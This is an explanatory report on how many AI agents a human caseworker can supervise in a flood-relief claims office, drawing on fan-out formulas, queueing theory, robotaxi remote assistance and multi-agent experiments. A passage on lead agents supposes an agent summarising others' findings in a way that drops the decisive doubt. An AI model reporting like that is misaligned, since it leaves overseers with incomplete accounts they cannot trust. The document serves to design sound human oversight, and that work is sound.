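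Deleting a wrong rule may not remove its effects. Wang and colleagues describe how a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, records of those actions enter memory, and another agent infers the same rule from them. They found associations consistent with this cycle but did not prove that it caused the repeated errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent's performance dropped sharply within 500 runs after researchers added errors to its stored cases. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing the memory limited the spread of an error more than correcting the affected conversation alone, and that doing both almost eliminated it.

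The office should therefore test a new rule on old claims, then give it to a few agents before the rest. Each claim file should list the rules the agent used and their versions. If a rule proves wrong, the office can then find every claim that depended on it, reopen those claims and stop agents from using them as examples.

### Caseworkers who disagree

Two specialists may give opposite instructions and both be right. One caseworker accepts handwritten estimates because the builders in her district are honest but old-fashioned, while another rejects them after several frauds. Limiting each rule to the caseworker's own district solves this. If both caseworkers claim to know the same builder, a person needs to decide, and until then the agents should treat his estimates as doubtful.

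Software can settle the conflict badly without anyone noticing. In Tran and colleagues' system, a newer directive replaces an older one of the same kind for the same robot. That is sensible with a single supervisor, as they assume. With two, one supervisor's directive would replace the other's just because it was entered later, and they acknowledge that such teams would first need a way to arbitrate.

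### Confidences and reasons to hold back

A caseworker should not record some of what she knows without permission. She may have learned that the River Road houses are one household because a daughter told her in confidence that her mother has dementia and can no longer cook. The agents need only the fact that the houses share a kitchen. The caseworker can confirm this on a visit and ask the family's permission to record it. If they refuse, she can leave it out and handle those claims herself.

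Removing names from a record afterwards is less reliable. Ekelhart and colleagues note that agents' memories and logs mix a worker's judgement with details of the client who prompted it, so deleting those details may destroy the lesson, and a record that preserves it may still reveal the client. Professionals seem aware of this risk. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, participants who allowed AI to use their work cited sensitive information as a reason for withholding conversations, and also worried that an AI would misread the context.

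Caseworkers may also hold back knowledge to protect their jobs. Caixin Global (2026) reports that companies want workers to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows that will remain after they leave, and that training an AI replacement is now an unspoken part of many workers' jobs. These workers have some grounds for complaint, because in the customer-support study the best performers supplied the examples but were the group whose productivity did not improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for such data, partly because the system may get worse at new problems if the best workers stop producing original answers.

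Ekelhart and colleagues suggest storing a worker's general methods separately from client facts, under the worker's control or joint control. She could then take her methods when she leaves, while the River Road note stayed in the office. This would not settle how much the office owes her for the methods. The office could start by counting the time she spends writing rules as part of her workload. It could also let her choose between credit and anonymity, since Song and colleagues' participants differed on which they wanted.

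The office also has a selfish reason not to replace a caseworker with her written rules. The River Road note expires in May, and someone the family trusts will have to go back and ask who lives there.

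## Working out how many agents one specialist can supervise

Good instructions reduce how often agents need a caseworker, but she still has to answer their questions and check their work. To estimate how many agents she can supervise, an office can start with a formula from robotics that requires only two measurements. It usually overestimates the number, mainly because several agents can need her at the same time.

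### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines two measures of how much of an operator's attention a robot takes up. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back up to that level.

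A robot that takes IT minutes of attention in every NT + IT minutes uses a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of her time. Its fan-out, the number of such robots she can supervise, is one divided by that fraction:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

Suppose an agent works alone on a flood claim for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes from a caseworker. Each such agent takes up a tenth of her time, so she can supervise ten, a number called the fan-out. She attends to the agents in turn, and as she finishes with the tenth, the first needs her again. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea to work out how an operator could use the time a robot leaves free for other robots or different tasks.

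As with Garicano's formula, faster agents would lower this number but not the number of claims she gets through.

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time, the three minutes here, into choosing which robot to help, regaining the context, planning what the robot should do and expressing the plan as a command. They suspected that regaining context limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. A caseworker who returns to a claim after dealing with nine others has to remember which house it was and what she had asked the agent to find out. This probably takes longer the more agents she has. If supervising ten agents lengthened each interaction from three minutes to five, the fan-out would fall to 6.4.

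Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first measured it by leaving simulated robots alone in a maze until they arrived or got stuck. In actual use the robots ran for much shorter periods, because people redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end and gave shorter journeys to robots they didn't trust. An office that timed its agents on old claims with nobody watching would overestimate neglect time in the same way. It should record how long agents run during ordinary work before they stall or a caseworker steps in.

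### Agents that wait

In practice, two agents will sometimes need the caseworker at once, and she may not notice that a third has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time an agent or vehicle spends waiting for attention (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With no waiting, this equals the original formula. With four minutes of waiting per cycle, the fan-out in the example drops from ten to 27/7 + 1, or about 4.9. Cummings and Mitchell count time spent regaining context as part of IT, but four extra minutes of it would lower the fan-out by the same amount.

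In a test of the idea, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the supervisors changed the plans when targets or threats changed. On average, people spent 82 seconds working out and sending a solution, and drones waited 35 seconds in a queue. But drones needed attention for 264 seconds without the person realising it. In the busier sessions, including all the delays cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software.

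Even the most automated version, which fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds, lost 36%. A version that recommended changes to the schedule did badly because people became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, in both easy and hard sessions, most of the delay came from people not noticing that an agent needed them. This suggests that a clear signal from a stopped agent may help more than a faster way of answering it.

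Cummings and Mitchell's formula may be too pessimistic for office work. It counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of the caseworker's attention, although a waiting agent takes none of her time. That makes sense for a drone in danger, but a claims agent can usually stop safely. Suppose the 27 minutes and the three minutes are averages, and actual times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few very long ones. Queueing theory predicts that a caseworker with eight agents would be busy 71% of the time, and each agent would wait for her a little under four minutes per cycle. With ten agents, she would be busy 83% of the time and the average wait would be six minutes. Whether she should have five agents or eight therefore depends on how much a four-minute wait matters.

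### Why queues grow so quickly

After a flood, claims keep arriving even when caseworkers are behind, so an office also has to consider utilisation, the share of a specialist's available time spent supervising. If a claim reached a caseworker exactly every 15 minutes and each check took exactly 12, she would be busy 80% of the time and no claim would wait. In practice, claims arrive in bunches, and some take much longer to check than others. She can't use a quiet half-hour at ten to check claims that arrive at eleven, so some claims will wait even if she has spare time over the whole day.

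For one specialist with random arrivals, the average wait before a check starts is

wait = U / (1 − U) × S × (1 + C²) / 2,

where U is utilisation, S is the average length of a check, and C measures how much checks vary in length (their standard deviation divided by their average). If checks vary as widely as the agents' times did in the last example, C is 1 and the last factor disappears. If every check takes exactly the same time, C is 0 and the wait is half as long. These are the results for checks that average 12 minutes:

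| Utilisation | Claims arriving per hour | Average wait if checks vary widely | Average wait if all checks take 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 70% | 3.5 | 28 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 | 108 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 4.75 | 228 minutes | 114 minutes |

Going from 70% to 90% adds only one claim an hour but makes the average wait almost four times as long. At 100%, the queue keeps growing. These are long-run averages, so waits will be shorter in an office that starts each morning with an empty queue. Flood claims probably fall between the last two columns, since some take two minutes and others an hour, but few are near either extreme.

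### How good is the 70% guideline?

Cummings and Mitchell write that people who supervise automated systems perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. They cite three earlier studies, one co-written by Cummings. Their drone experiment didn't test this threshold, since it compared types of software and numbers of unexpected events rather than levels of utilisation (the share of time a supervisor is busy). They also call utilisation a gross measure because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. For example, it would count an hour of routine approvals the same as an hour of disputed claims.

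The guideline is therefore a reasonable warning against filling a specialist's day, but weak evidence for exactly 70% in a claims office. Queueing theory doesn't single out 70% either, because the wait rises smoothly, and more steeply as the specialist gets busier. The wait also doesn't always matter. A family that expects its money next week won't notice if a caseworker checks the claim 108 minutes later, but even 14 minutes is too long for a family on the telephone with an agent.

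A better argument for spare time in a small office is that people fall ill. If four caseworkers are each busy 70% of the time and one is off sick, the other three would be busy 93% of the time if they took over her checks. If they had started at 80%, they would have 107% of the work they could handle, and the queue would grow until she came back. These figures hold only if the others can judge claims from her district, which they often can't.

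### The flood-relief office's limit

Checking all 400 claims a day, at 12 minutes each, would take 4,800 minutes. The four caseworkers each work eight hours a day. If home visits, calls and writing notes for the agents take two of those hours, the four have a total of 1,440 minutes left. If they plan to use 70% of that time, they have 1,008 minutes, enough to check 84 claims, or 21%. That is about half of the 160 they could check if they did nothing else and never paused.

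The office can now choose between a larger volume and a larger share of checked claims. If an agent takes half an hour per claim and runs for eight hours, it completes 16 a day, so the choice looks like this:

| Share of claims a caseworker checks | Claims per day | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84 | About 5 |
| Half | 168 | About 11 |
| 21% | 400 | 25 |
| 10% | 840 | About 53 |

The right row depends on what the agents do and how well they do it. Five agents might be too many if they handled refusals badly, and 53 could be acceptable if they only confirmed that forms were complete. The office should choose a row deliberately, because otherwise the share of claims checked falls each time somebody starts more agents. To process 400 claims a day and check every one, the office would need 20 caseworkers, or checks that took two and a half minutes.

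The 84 checks are a starting point rather than a hard limit. Many checks can wait until the afternoon, so caseworkers can do them in quiet periods without delaying urgent answers. With no slack, they could do 120 a day, but that would leave no margin for absences. If the guideline does reflect a real decline in attention, the extra 36 checks might also lower the quality of all 120.

### What people have managed with robots

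In Olsen and Wood's experiments, groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could keep busy, and the researchers counted how many were moving on average. The simplest robots drove straight ahead until they hit something, and people kept 1.5 of them moving. They kept 2.9 moving when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around whatever was nearby. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. In the original mazes, they kept 4.0 of the planning robots moving, down from 5.1, when they had a smaller screen and had to scroll.

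The races had cash prizes because some participants in earlier sessions had collected their payment without really trying. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the number in motion dropped from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one moving all the time.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) says Olsen and Wood's experiments found a plateau at about eight robots, after which adding more brought diminishing returns. Olsen and Wood's own paper reports no such plateau, and mentions a range of four to 12 only as a hypothetical example of what researchers might have to test. The measured averages ran from 0.9 to 9.1, so an office shouldn't treat eight as a natural human limit.

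More recent work with vehicles has not produced an agreed number either. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* cites earlier estimates ranging from two to 12 vehicles or robots per person. It attributes much of the disagreement to studies that mixed watching with intervening, because interventions vary so much in length and difficulty. In its own experiment, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles without intervening. Coventry University, where the researchers work, concluded that having one operator watch five vehicles keeps operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. Someone who also had to take control of the vehicles would probably manage fewer.

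#### One person, 174 vehicles

One person can control far more machines when a single command goes to many of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes trials in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In November 2021, one person controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles at once.

The operator used gestures to give high-level commands to the swarm of 174 vehicles as a whole, rather than steering each one. Each command called up a tactic, which software broke down into simpler behaviours and then into algorithms that moved individual vehicles. Taranta and colleagues explain that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each works independently and needs its own commands. It can grow even faster if the robots have to coordinate closely, as when two vehicles push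 the corners of the same box. The swarm interface avoided both kinds of growth by leaving the coordination to software.

Becker and colleagues used an online game in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots by giving them all the same push. Players moved an object through a maze fastest with about 130 robots. In another version, they did better when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot.

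A caseworker can also use shared commands. She could tell every agent to accept late claims from a street that had no electricity for a week, with little more effort for 250 agents than for 25. But deciding whether the flood ruined a particular kitchen requires looking at that kitchen separately, so the figure of 174 vehicles doesn't indicate how many such decisions she can make. A summary display could also hide the one claim she needs to review.

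### What people manage with coding agents

Software developers are a closer comparison because their agents read and write rather than move. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers for *ParallelPilot*, and eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. This fits a survey in which workers' productivity peaked at three AI tools. The developers' individual maximums on their own machines ranged from three to eight sessions, though one had also given small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

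Fan-out is calculated as if agents don't interfere with one another, so their tasks need to be separate. One developer found that when sessions changed the same parts of a project, reconciling the changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have. The flood-relief office has a similar problem with the claims for 14 and 16 River Road. If two agents handle them at the same time, a caseworker may have to reconcile two versions of one household.

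In the trial of the planning tool and dashboard, 16 developers had 20 minutes to do six small jobs with the tool and 20 minutes to do six similar ones without it. The tool raised their average peak number of agents from 2.3 to 3.3. It also raised the number of jobs completed per minute from 0.27 to 0.45, the 63% increase mentioned earlier. Fourteen developers finished all six jobs with the tool, compared with eight without it.

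The developers' ratings suggest that the gain came from noticing sooner when an agent had finished or needed them. Their score for this rose from 3.6 to 6.2 on a seven-point scale. Delays in noticing also did the most damage in the drone experiment. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, and nine of the 16 said the tool made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' output. One admitted tending to keep moving forward, asking fewer questions and inspecting less.

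Some also missed the tedious work of piecing together what each agent had done, because it had helped them remember. Olsen and Goodrich had recommended showing this information on the screen so that supervisors could regain context faster. Showing it probably does help them do that, but a supervisor who has never had to work out the state of a job may understand it less well when she has to intervene.

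The trial left out reviewing code and merging it into a larger project, which make up much of a developer's supervision work, so the 63% gain is only in finished work, not checked work. Most participants were also fairly new to running several agents, so experienced people might gain less. If a similar dashboard helped the relief office's agents finish 63% more claims, they would finish 652 a day. With the same 84 checks, the share checked would fall from 21% to 13%.

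### Why longer runs may not help

According to the formula, a specialist can supervise more agents if each works alone for longer, provided the attention each needs afterwards increases proportionally less. If an agent works alone for 54 minutes instead of 27 but needs six minutes of attention instead of three, the fan-out is still ten. If it needs nine minutes because the result is harder to follow, the fan-out falls to seven.

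The effect depends on what the attention consists of. Suppose a caseworker needs c minutes to regain the context of a claim, however long the run was, plus r minutes of review for every minute the agent worked. Then IT = c + r × NT, and

fan-out = 1 + NT / (c + r × NT).

However long the agent runs, this can never exceed 1 + 1/r.

If two of the three minutes go to regaining context and one to review, an agent that worked for 108 minutes would need six minutes of attention, and the fan-out would rise from ten to 19. If all three minutes go to review, the fan-out would stay at ten however long the agent ran. An office should therefore find out how much of its caseworkers' time goes to review before it pays for agents that can run longer.

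In programming, full review would take up nearly all of a developer's time. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person concentrating can read 20 to 40. Each minute of an agent's writing would therefore take 3.5 to 10 minutes to read. Anyone who read every line could supervise at most 1.3 agents, even if they ran all night. Developers can supervise three only because they don't read everything and can rely on automatic tests for part of the checking.

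Many other trades have no such tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that software is an exception, because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person's judgement. In long plans, early errors compound with every later step. In the failed runs described in the first section, the median error came 18% of the way through. In a five-hour run, that would be after 54 minutes, with more than four hours of work still to come. A reviewer who finds such an error can't just correct one line, because much of the later work may depend on it.

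Longer reviews also lead to longer waits, even when the caseworker is no busier. At 70% utilisation, if checks average 12 minutes but vary widely, the average wait is 28 minutes. If the office combined the same work into reviews averaging 30 minutes, the average wait would be 70 minutes.

Olsen and Goodrich recognised early on that neglect time, the time a robot can safely go without attention, could mislead designers. Slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, but the job takes longer. They also imagined a robot that could reason independently for a long time but needed its instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take so long that the operator had less free time than before. A caseworker who spends an hour writing a perfect brief for an agent that then runs for three hours is in a similar position. The hour of writing counts as attention, so even with no review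 the fan-out would be four.

More capable agents will probably still raise fan-out in many offices. They make fewer mistakes, and they can show the evidence beside each decision so that a caseworker can check it faster. Both improvements reduce the amount of review needed per minute of agent work, which longer runs alone don't do.

### Signs of too many agents

Oversight saturation is easy to miss because the number of finished claims keeps rising. The office therefore needs to look at what happens between an agent finishing or stopping and a caseworker dealing with it. Several signs suggest that a specialist has too many agents:

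- **Agents stand idle without anyone noticing.** The office can record how long it takes from an agent's request until a caseworker opens the claim. If she opens it late although she wasn't busy with another claim, she has probably lost track.
- **Extra agents don't increase the number at work.** The office can count the working agents every ten minutes, as Olsen and Wood did with robots. If it goes from 20 agents to 25 and the average number at work stays at 17, the new ones are only lengthening the queue.
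- **The queue no longer clears.** A bad Tuesday is normal, but a queue that is longer every Friday means that claims arrive faster than caseworkers can check them.
- **Checks get shorter although the claims are no easier.** If the average drops from 12 minutes to six, the caseworkers should be able to say which part of the check the agents or the software now do for them. If they can't, they are probably skipping something.
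- **Caseworkers forget what they asked for.** One of the developers in the interviews couldn't remember what he or she had told an agent by the time they got back to its window. In the relief office, this might show up as contradictory instructions on the same claim.
- **Work with no queue disappears.** Home visits get postponed and notes like the one about River Road expire without anyone renewing them. No agent is waiting for this work, so it is the easiest to drop, but it is how the caseworkers keep up with their districts.

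Any of these signs can have another cause. Checks may get shorter because the caseworkers have learned what to look for, and a queue may grow because someone is on holiday. The office can test whether a caseworker has too many agents by giving her a third fewer for two weeks, without changing the kinds of claims she receives. If she completes as many careful checks as before and gets back to her home visits, she had too many. If she completes fewer checks and has time to spare, the office can give the agents back to her.

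## Organising several specialists and their agents as a team

Even if the flood-relief office gives each caseworker a sensible load, one of them may have six claims waiting while another has none. How long families wait therefore depends partly on which caseworkers may take which claims. The office can choose between three designs:

- **Districts.** Each caseworker owns one district and supervises the agents that work on its claims.
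- **One shared queue.** All claims that need a person join the same queue, and the next free caseworker takes the oldest.
- **Triage.** A person or an AI looks at each claim first and decides who should get it and how soon.

### What a shared queue saves

Suppose 14 claims an hour reach the four caseworkers, or 3.5 each, and a check takes 12 minutes on average. Each caseworker is then busy 70% of the time. If they have separate queues, the formula for a single specialist gives an average wait of 28 minutes.

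The formula for a shared queue comes from the engineer A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. It assumes that claims arrive at random and independently of one another, and that the lengths of checks follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones. With n caseworkers, utilisation U and an average check of S minutes,

wait = P × S / (n × (1 − U)),

where P is the probability that a new claim finds everyone busy. For four caseworkers,

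P = T / (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + T), with a = 4U and T = a⁴ / (24 × (1 − U)).

At 70% utilisation, a is 2.8, T is 8.54 and P is 0.43. The average wait is 0.43 × 12 / (4 × 0.3), or about 4 minutes. Caseworkers work no harder than before, but claims move faster because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a queue.

This calculation treats the caseworkers as interchangeable, which they aren't. Suppose a caseworker needs 18 minutes for a claim from someone else's district, because she has to look up streets and builders that the district's own caseworker knows. If claims go to whoever is free, only about a quarter reach the caseworker who knows the district. The average check rises to 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 18 = 16.5 minutes, and utilisation rises with it.

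| Design | Average check | Time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate district queues | 12 minutes | 70% | 28 minutes |
| Shared queue, if every district were equally familiar | 12 minutes | 70% | 4 minutes |
| Shared queue, 18 minutes for an unfamiliar district | 16.5 minutes | 96% | About 100 minutes |

The last figure is a long-run average. An office that began with an empty queue might take weeks to reach it, so a short trial of a shared queue could look like a success. The shared queue is slower than separate ones once an unfamiliar district adds more than about four and a half minutes to a check.

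The slower checks may also be worse, because a caseworker can't look up a drain that nobody has written down. Each caseworker would also gradually lose touch with her own district, because she would handle about five claims a day from it instead of 21.

### Sharing only the general claims

The office can get much of the benefit by sharing only claims that need no local knowledge, such as those where a caseworker only compares receipts with a price list. Claims that need local knowledge go to the district's owner, who handles them first. The shared claims go to any caseworker who has no local claims waiting.

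Let p be the share of claims that need local knowledge. A local claim that arrives finds its caseworker busy 70% of the time. With exponential check times, the check in progress then has another 12 minutes to run on average, however long it has already taken, so this part of the wait averages 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 minutes. The claim must also wait for any local claims ahead of it. Together these give

wait for a local claim = 8.4 / (1 − 0.7p).

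If half the claims are local, they wait about 13 minutes instead of 28. If three-quarters are local, they wait about 18. Checks still average 12 minutes and the caseworkers are still busy 70% of the time, because no caseworker handles local claims from a district they don't know.

General claims now have lower priority. If half the claims were general and each caseworker kept her own, the general ones would wait 43 minutes on average. Sharing the general claims shortens the wait, since one waits only when all four caseworkers are busy. The office would still have to mark urgent claims, so that a family that urgently needs money is not put at the back because its claim is simple.

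Somebody also has to sort the claims. If a caseworker spent two minutes sorting each of the 84 claims the four can check in a day, she would use 168 minutes, nearly half her supervision time. An AI could sort them instead, but, as with the bad drain, it can't recognise when a claim needs knowledge it lacks. If half the claims are local and the AI mistakes one in ten of those for general, about four a day will go to a caseworker who may not know the street.

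A cautious office would therefore let the caseworkers define what counts as general. Each could list the streets, builders and kinds of damage she always wants to see herself, and software could send her those claims. The office could then test the sorting by giving a caseworker from another district 20 old claims marked as general. If she reaches the same decisions as the district's owner and takes no longer, the sorting is probably good enough. Even so, a caseworker who finds something odd in a general claim should be able to return it to the district's owner.

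### Experiments with shared robots

Researchers have tested separate and shared control with robots. In *Teams for Teams* (2010), pairs of operators ran a simulated search for victims in a city. In some pairs each operator had 12 robots, and in others the two shared all 24. Lee, Lee and colleagues called the effects "equivocal". *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and Chien, 2011) compared the same arrangements. The larger gain came from letting robots plan their own paths, though this may have left operators less aware of what was going on.

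Sharing a queue helps only by using time that would otherwise be idle. In theory, even two people who are busy 70% of the time would cut an average wait of 28 minutes to about 12 this way. The operators may have had too little idle time for sharing to make the clear difference expected in theory. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* reports that people who had to set each robot's route by hand were at or over their limits with 12 robots.

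Pairs who shared robots also had to agree on who would do what. Some pairs jointly controlled all the robots, some split them into two groups, and in others one operator led while the other assisted. A caseworker team with a shared queue would also have to agree on who does what, unless software assigned each claim to one person.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, found that specialising in particular tasks was correlated with better performance when several operators supervised robots. They also saw signs that coordinating operators had spare capacity. Both findings fit the mixed design, but the correlation doesn't show that specialising improved performance. None of these robots came from a district that one operator knew better than the other, which should have favoured sharing. The weak results are therefore a reason not to expect the full gain that queueing theory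 predicts.

### Robotaxi assistance as a shared pool

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote assistants. A vehicle can send them a request for help when its software can't confidently determine what to do. The assistants usually can't steer the vehicle. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that assistants at Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, can only offer information or advice. The truck acts on this input only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to pull over by itself.

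The robotaxi company Waymo uses a shared pool of assistants. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That makes about 43 vehicles per assistant, although not all the vehicles are on the road at once. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) gives an unofficial estimate of 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October, so the ratio may have changed.

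Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry, describes how the pool works:

1. A car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It keeps driving or waits safely in the meantime.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant with a certificate for that kind of task. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
3. The assistant answers, usually within seconds. The car can accept or reject the advice, and often it has settled the question before the answer arrives.
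4. The assistant returns to the pool and may get a request from a different car next.

Waymo has a senior team in the United States that deals with collisions, the police and other complicated events. The team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its assistants more control, letting them drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

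Large pools are very efficient when requests are independent. By Erlang's formula, if 70 people were each busy 90% of the time, the average wait would be only about 4% of the time it takes to handle an average request. With one person working alone and equally busy, the wait would be nine times the handling time. The pool also suits the work because an assistant can judge most requests from what the cameras show. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* describes a filing in which Tesla argues that domestic staff know the local road rules better than Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. Tesla is a competitor, and Waymo says it trains those assistants in the rules. In any case, a company can teach road rules in a course, but it could not teach a caseworker's knowledge of her district that way.

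There is little public evidence on quality. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often assistants step in. Without that figure, 43 vehicles per assistant could mean that the cars rarely need help or that the assistants are overworked. The report also cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. A car's ability to reject advice therefore does not catch every mistake an assistant makes.

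#### When everyone asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a confirmation request. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

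The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless vehicles, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes.

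Erlang's formula does not account for such a day, because it assumes that requests arrive independently. Floods also break this assumption. If a river floods one district, the office may get 60 claims from it in a morning. The caseworker who owns the district would need 12 hours to check them, or two days at six hours of checking a day. If the other three caseworkers dropped their own work and needed 18 minutes per claim, the four could finish in four hours, with the owner checking 20 claims and her colleagues 40. Sharing unfamiliar claims works poorly as a routine but can help in an emergency, especially if the owner keeps the difficult ones.

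A team can also reduce the number of requests. After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they would send fewer requests at dark signals. A caseworker can do the same with one instruction to all her agents. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and puts fewer cars on the road if necessary. The office could similarly pause some of its agents to stop finished work from piling up and going out of date, though this would not make checking claims any faster.

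Some requests have to be handled together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case. In the flood-relief office, the claims from 14 and 16 River Road should go to the same caseworker even if someone else is free.

Waymo told the city that it had since created a way to triage problems, but it declined to say how many assistants it has per vehicle. California's legislators considered setting that number by law. An earlier version of *SB 1246* required one assistant for every three vehicles, and a later version required one for every five. With a fleet of 3,000, the later version would mean 600 assistants if every car were on the road. The committee's analysis cited the Coventry experiment, in which people watched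 between three and nine vehicles. Waymo's assistants answer requests and don't watch particular cars, so the experiment is little help in working out how many Waymo needs.

From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of assistance sessions that could run at the same time, according to the digest of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The digest doesn't mention a ratio. Offices, too, can plan better from their busiest hour than from an average number of agents per caseworker.

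### Agents that lead other agents

A caseworker can also put one agent in charge of others. The lead agent splits a claim into jobs, gives them to other agents, compares their results and sends her a single recommendation. She no longer has to start each agent, notice when one has stalled or combine five reports. If this reduced the time needed to check a claim from 12 minutes to six, the four caseworkers could check 168 claims a day instead of 84.

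The lead agent may leave out what the caseworker most needs to see. Suppose one agent reports that the tide mark in a kitchen is lower than the one next door, while three others find the receipts, the address and the flood map in order. The lead agent may write "evidence consistent with flood damage", which fairly describes most of what it received, but the caseworker would have questioned the tide mark. If summaries left out something decisive in one claim in ten, about 17 of her team's 168 daily checks would have little chance of finding the problem, yet the extra checks would look like better supervision in the office's statistics.

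A larger group of agents also does not necessarily give the lead agent better material. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a 2026 experiment by a joint laboratory of Harvard University and NTT Research, the research company of a Japanese telecommunications group. In its "Flag Game", each agent saw only part of a hidden flag, and the group had to exchange views to work out which country the flag belonged to. The researchers tried groups of four to 128 agents. Average accuracy peaked at 16 agents, levelled off at 32 and then fell.

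In one run that the researchers considered representative, a group of 16 agreed on the right country and a group of 64 split between two answers. More agents brought more pieces of the flag but also more interpretations, and agents that favoured a wrong answer could find others to support it. The researchers called a group polarised if no answer had a strong consensus and at least two answers each kept at least a quarter of the agents.

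Appointing a manager did not reliably solve this. The best result came from a group in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed reports from agents running the older GPT-4o. The same structure did much worse with GPT-4o as the manager. In groups of eight agents with equal rank, mixing the two models beat using either alone. This was apparently because GPT-4o kept more closely to what it had seen, while GPT-5.4 considered more alternatives.

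The number 16 applies to one artificial puzzle and to models that newer ones have surpassed. Most of the relief office's agents work on separate claims and never need to agree, so the office has no reason to stop at 16 agents in total. The result matters when many agents work on the same claim, where the office should start with a few and add more only if accuracy on old claims improves.

It should also require the lead agent to report disagreement. For each recommendation, the caseworker could see how many agents supported it, the best reason against it, and links to the photographs and documents supporting each side. If the agents disagreed, she would know that the claim deserves her time. Agreement would be less informative, since copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes.

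### Handing over between shifts

Agents can work overnight and while a caseworker is on holiday, so someone has to take over her open claims. Waymo's assistants typically work from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. or 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., so each shift overlaps with the next by an hour. When an assistant logs out, software sends new requests to someone else. Assistants have little to explain to whoever takes over, because most exchanges last seconds.

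A flood claim can stay open for weeks, and its file rarely contains everything the caseworker has in mind. Before she leaves, she should tell her replacement about four things:

- **Promises.** She may have told a family that they will hear by Friday.
- **Doubts.** She may suspect an invoice without having enough evidence to put that in the file.
- **Open questions.** An agent may be waiting for a surveyor's report, and somebody has to know what to do when it arrives.
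- **Temporary instructions.** If she told the agents to hold all claims involving a certain builder until Thursday, they may go on holding them after Thursday unless someone lifts the instruction.

An agent can draft the list of open questions and instructions from its records, but only the caseworker can supply the doubts and many of the promises. If she and her replacement each spend 15 minutes going through the list, the office does two or three fewer checks.

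For longer absences, it helps if someone who knows the area stays. In Afghanistan, infantry served for longer than the special forces, so they could brief incoming teams on village politics. The office could pair its districts, so that each caseworker spends a few hours a month on her partner's claims and visits, and the two never take leave at the same time. Otherwise, the replacement will be someone who has never seen the district and needs 18 minutes for every claim, if she can judge it at all.

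### When specialists disagree

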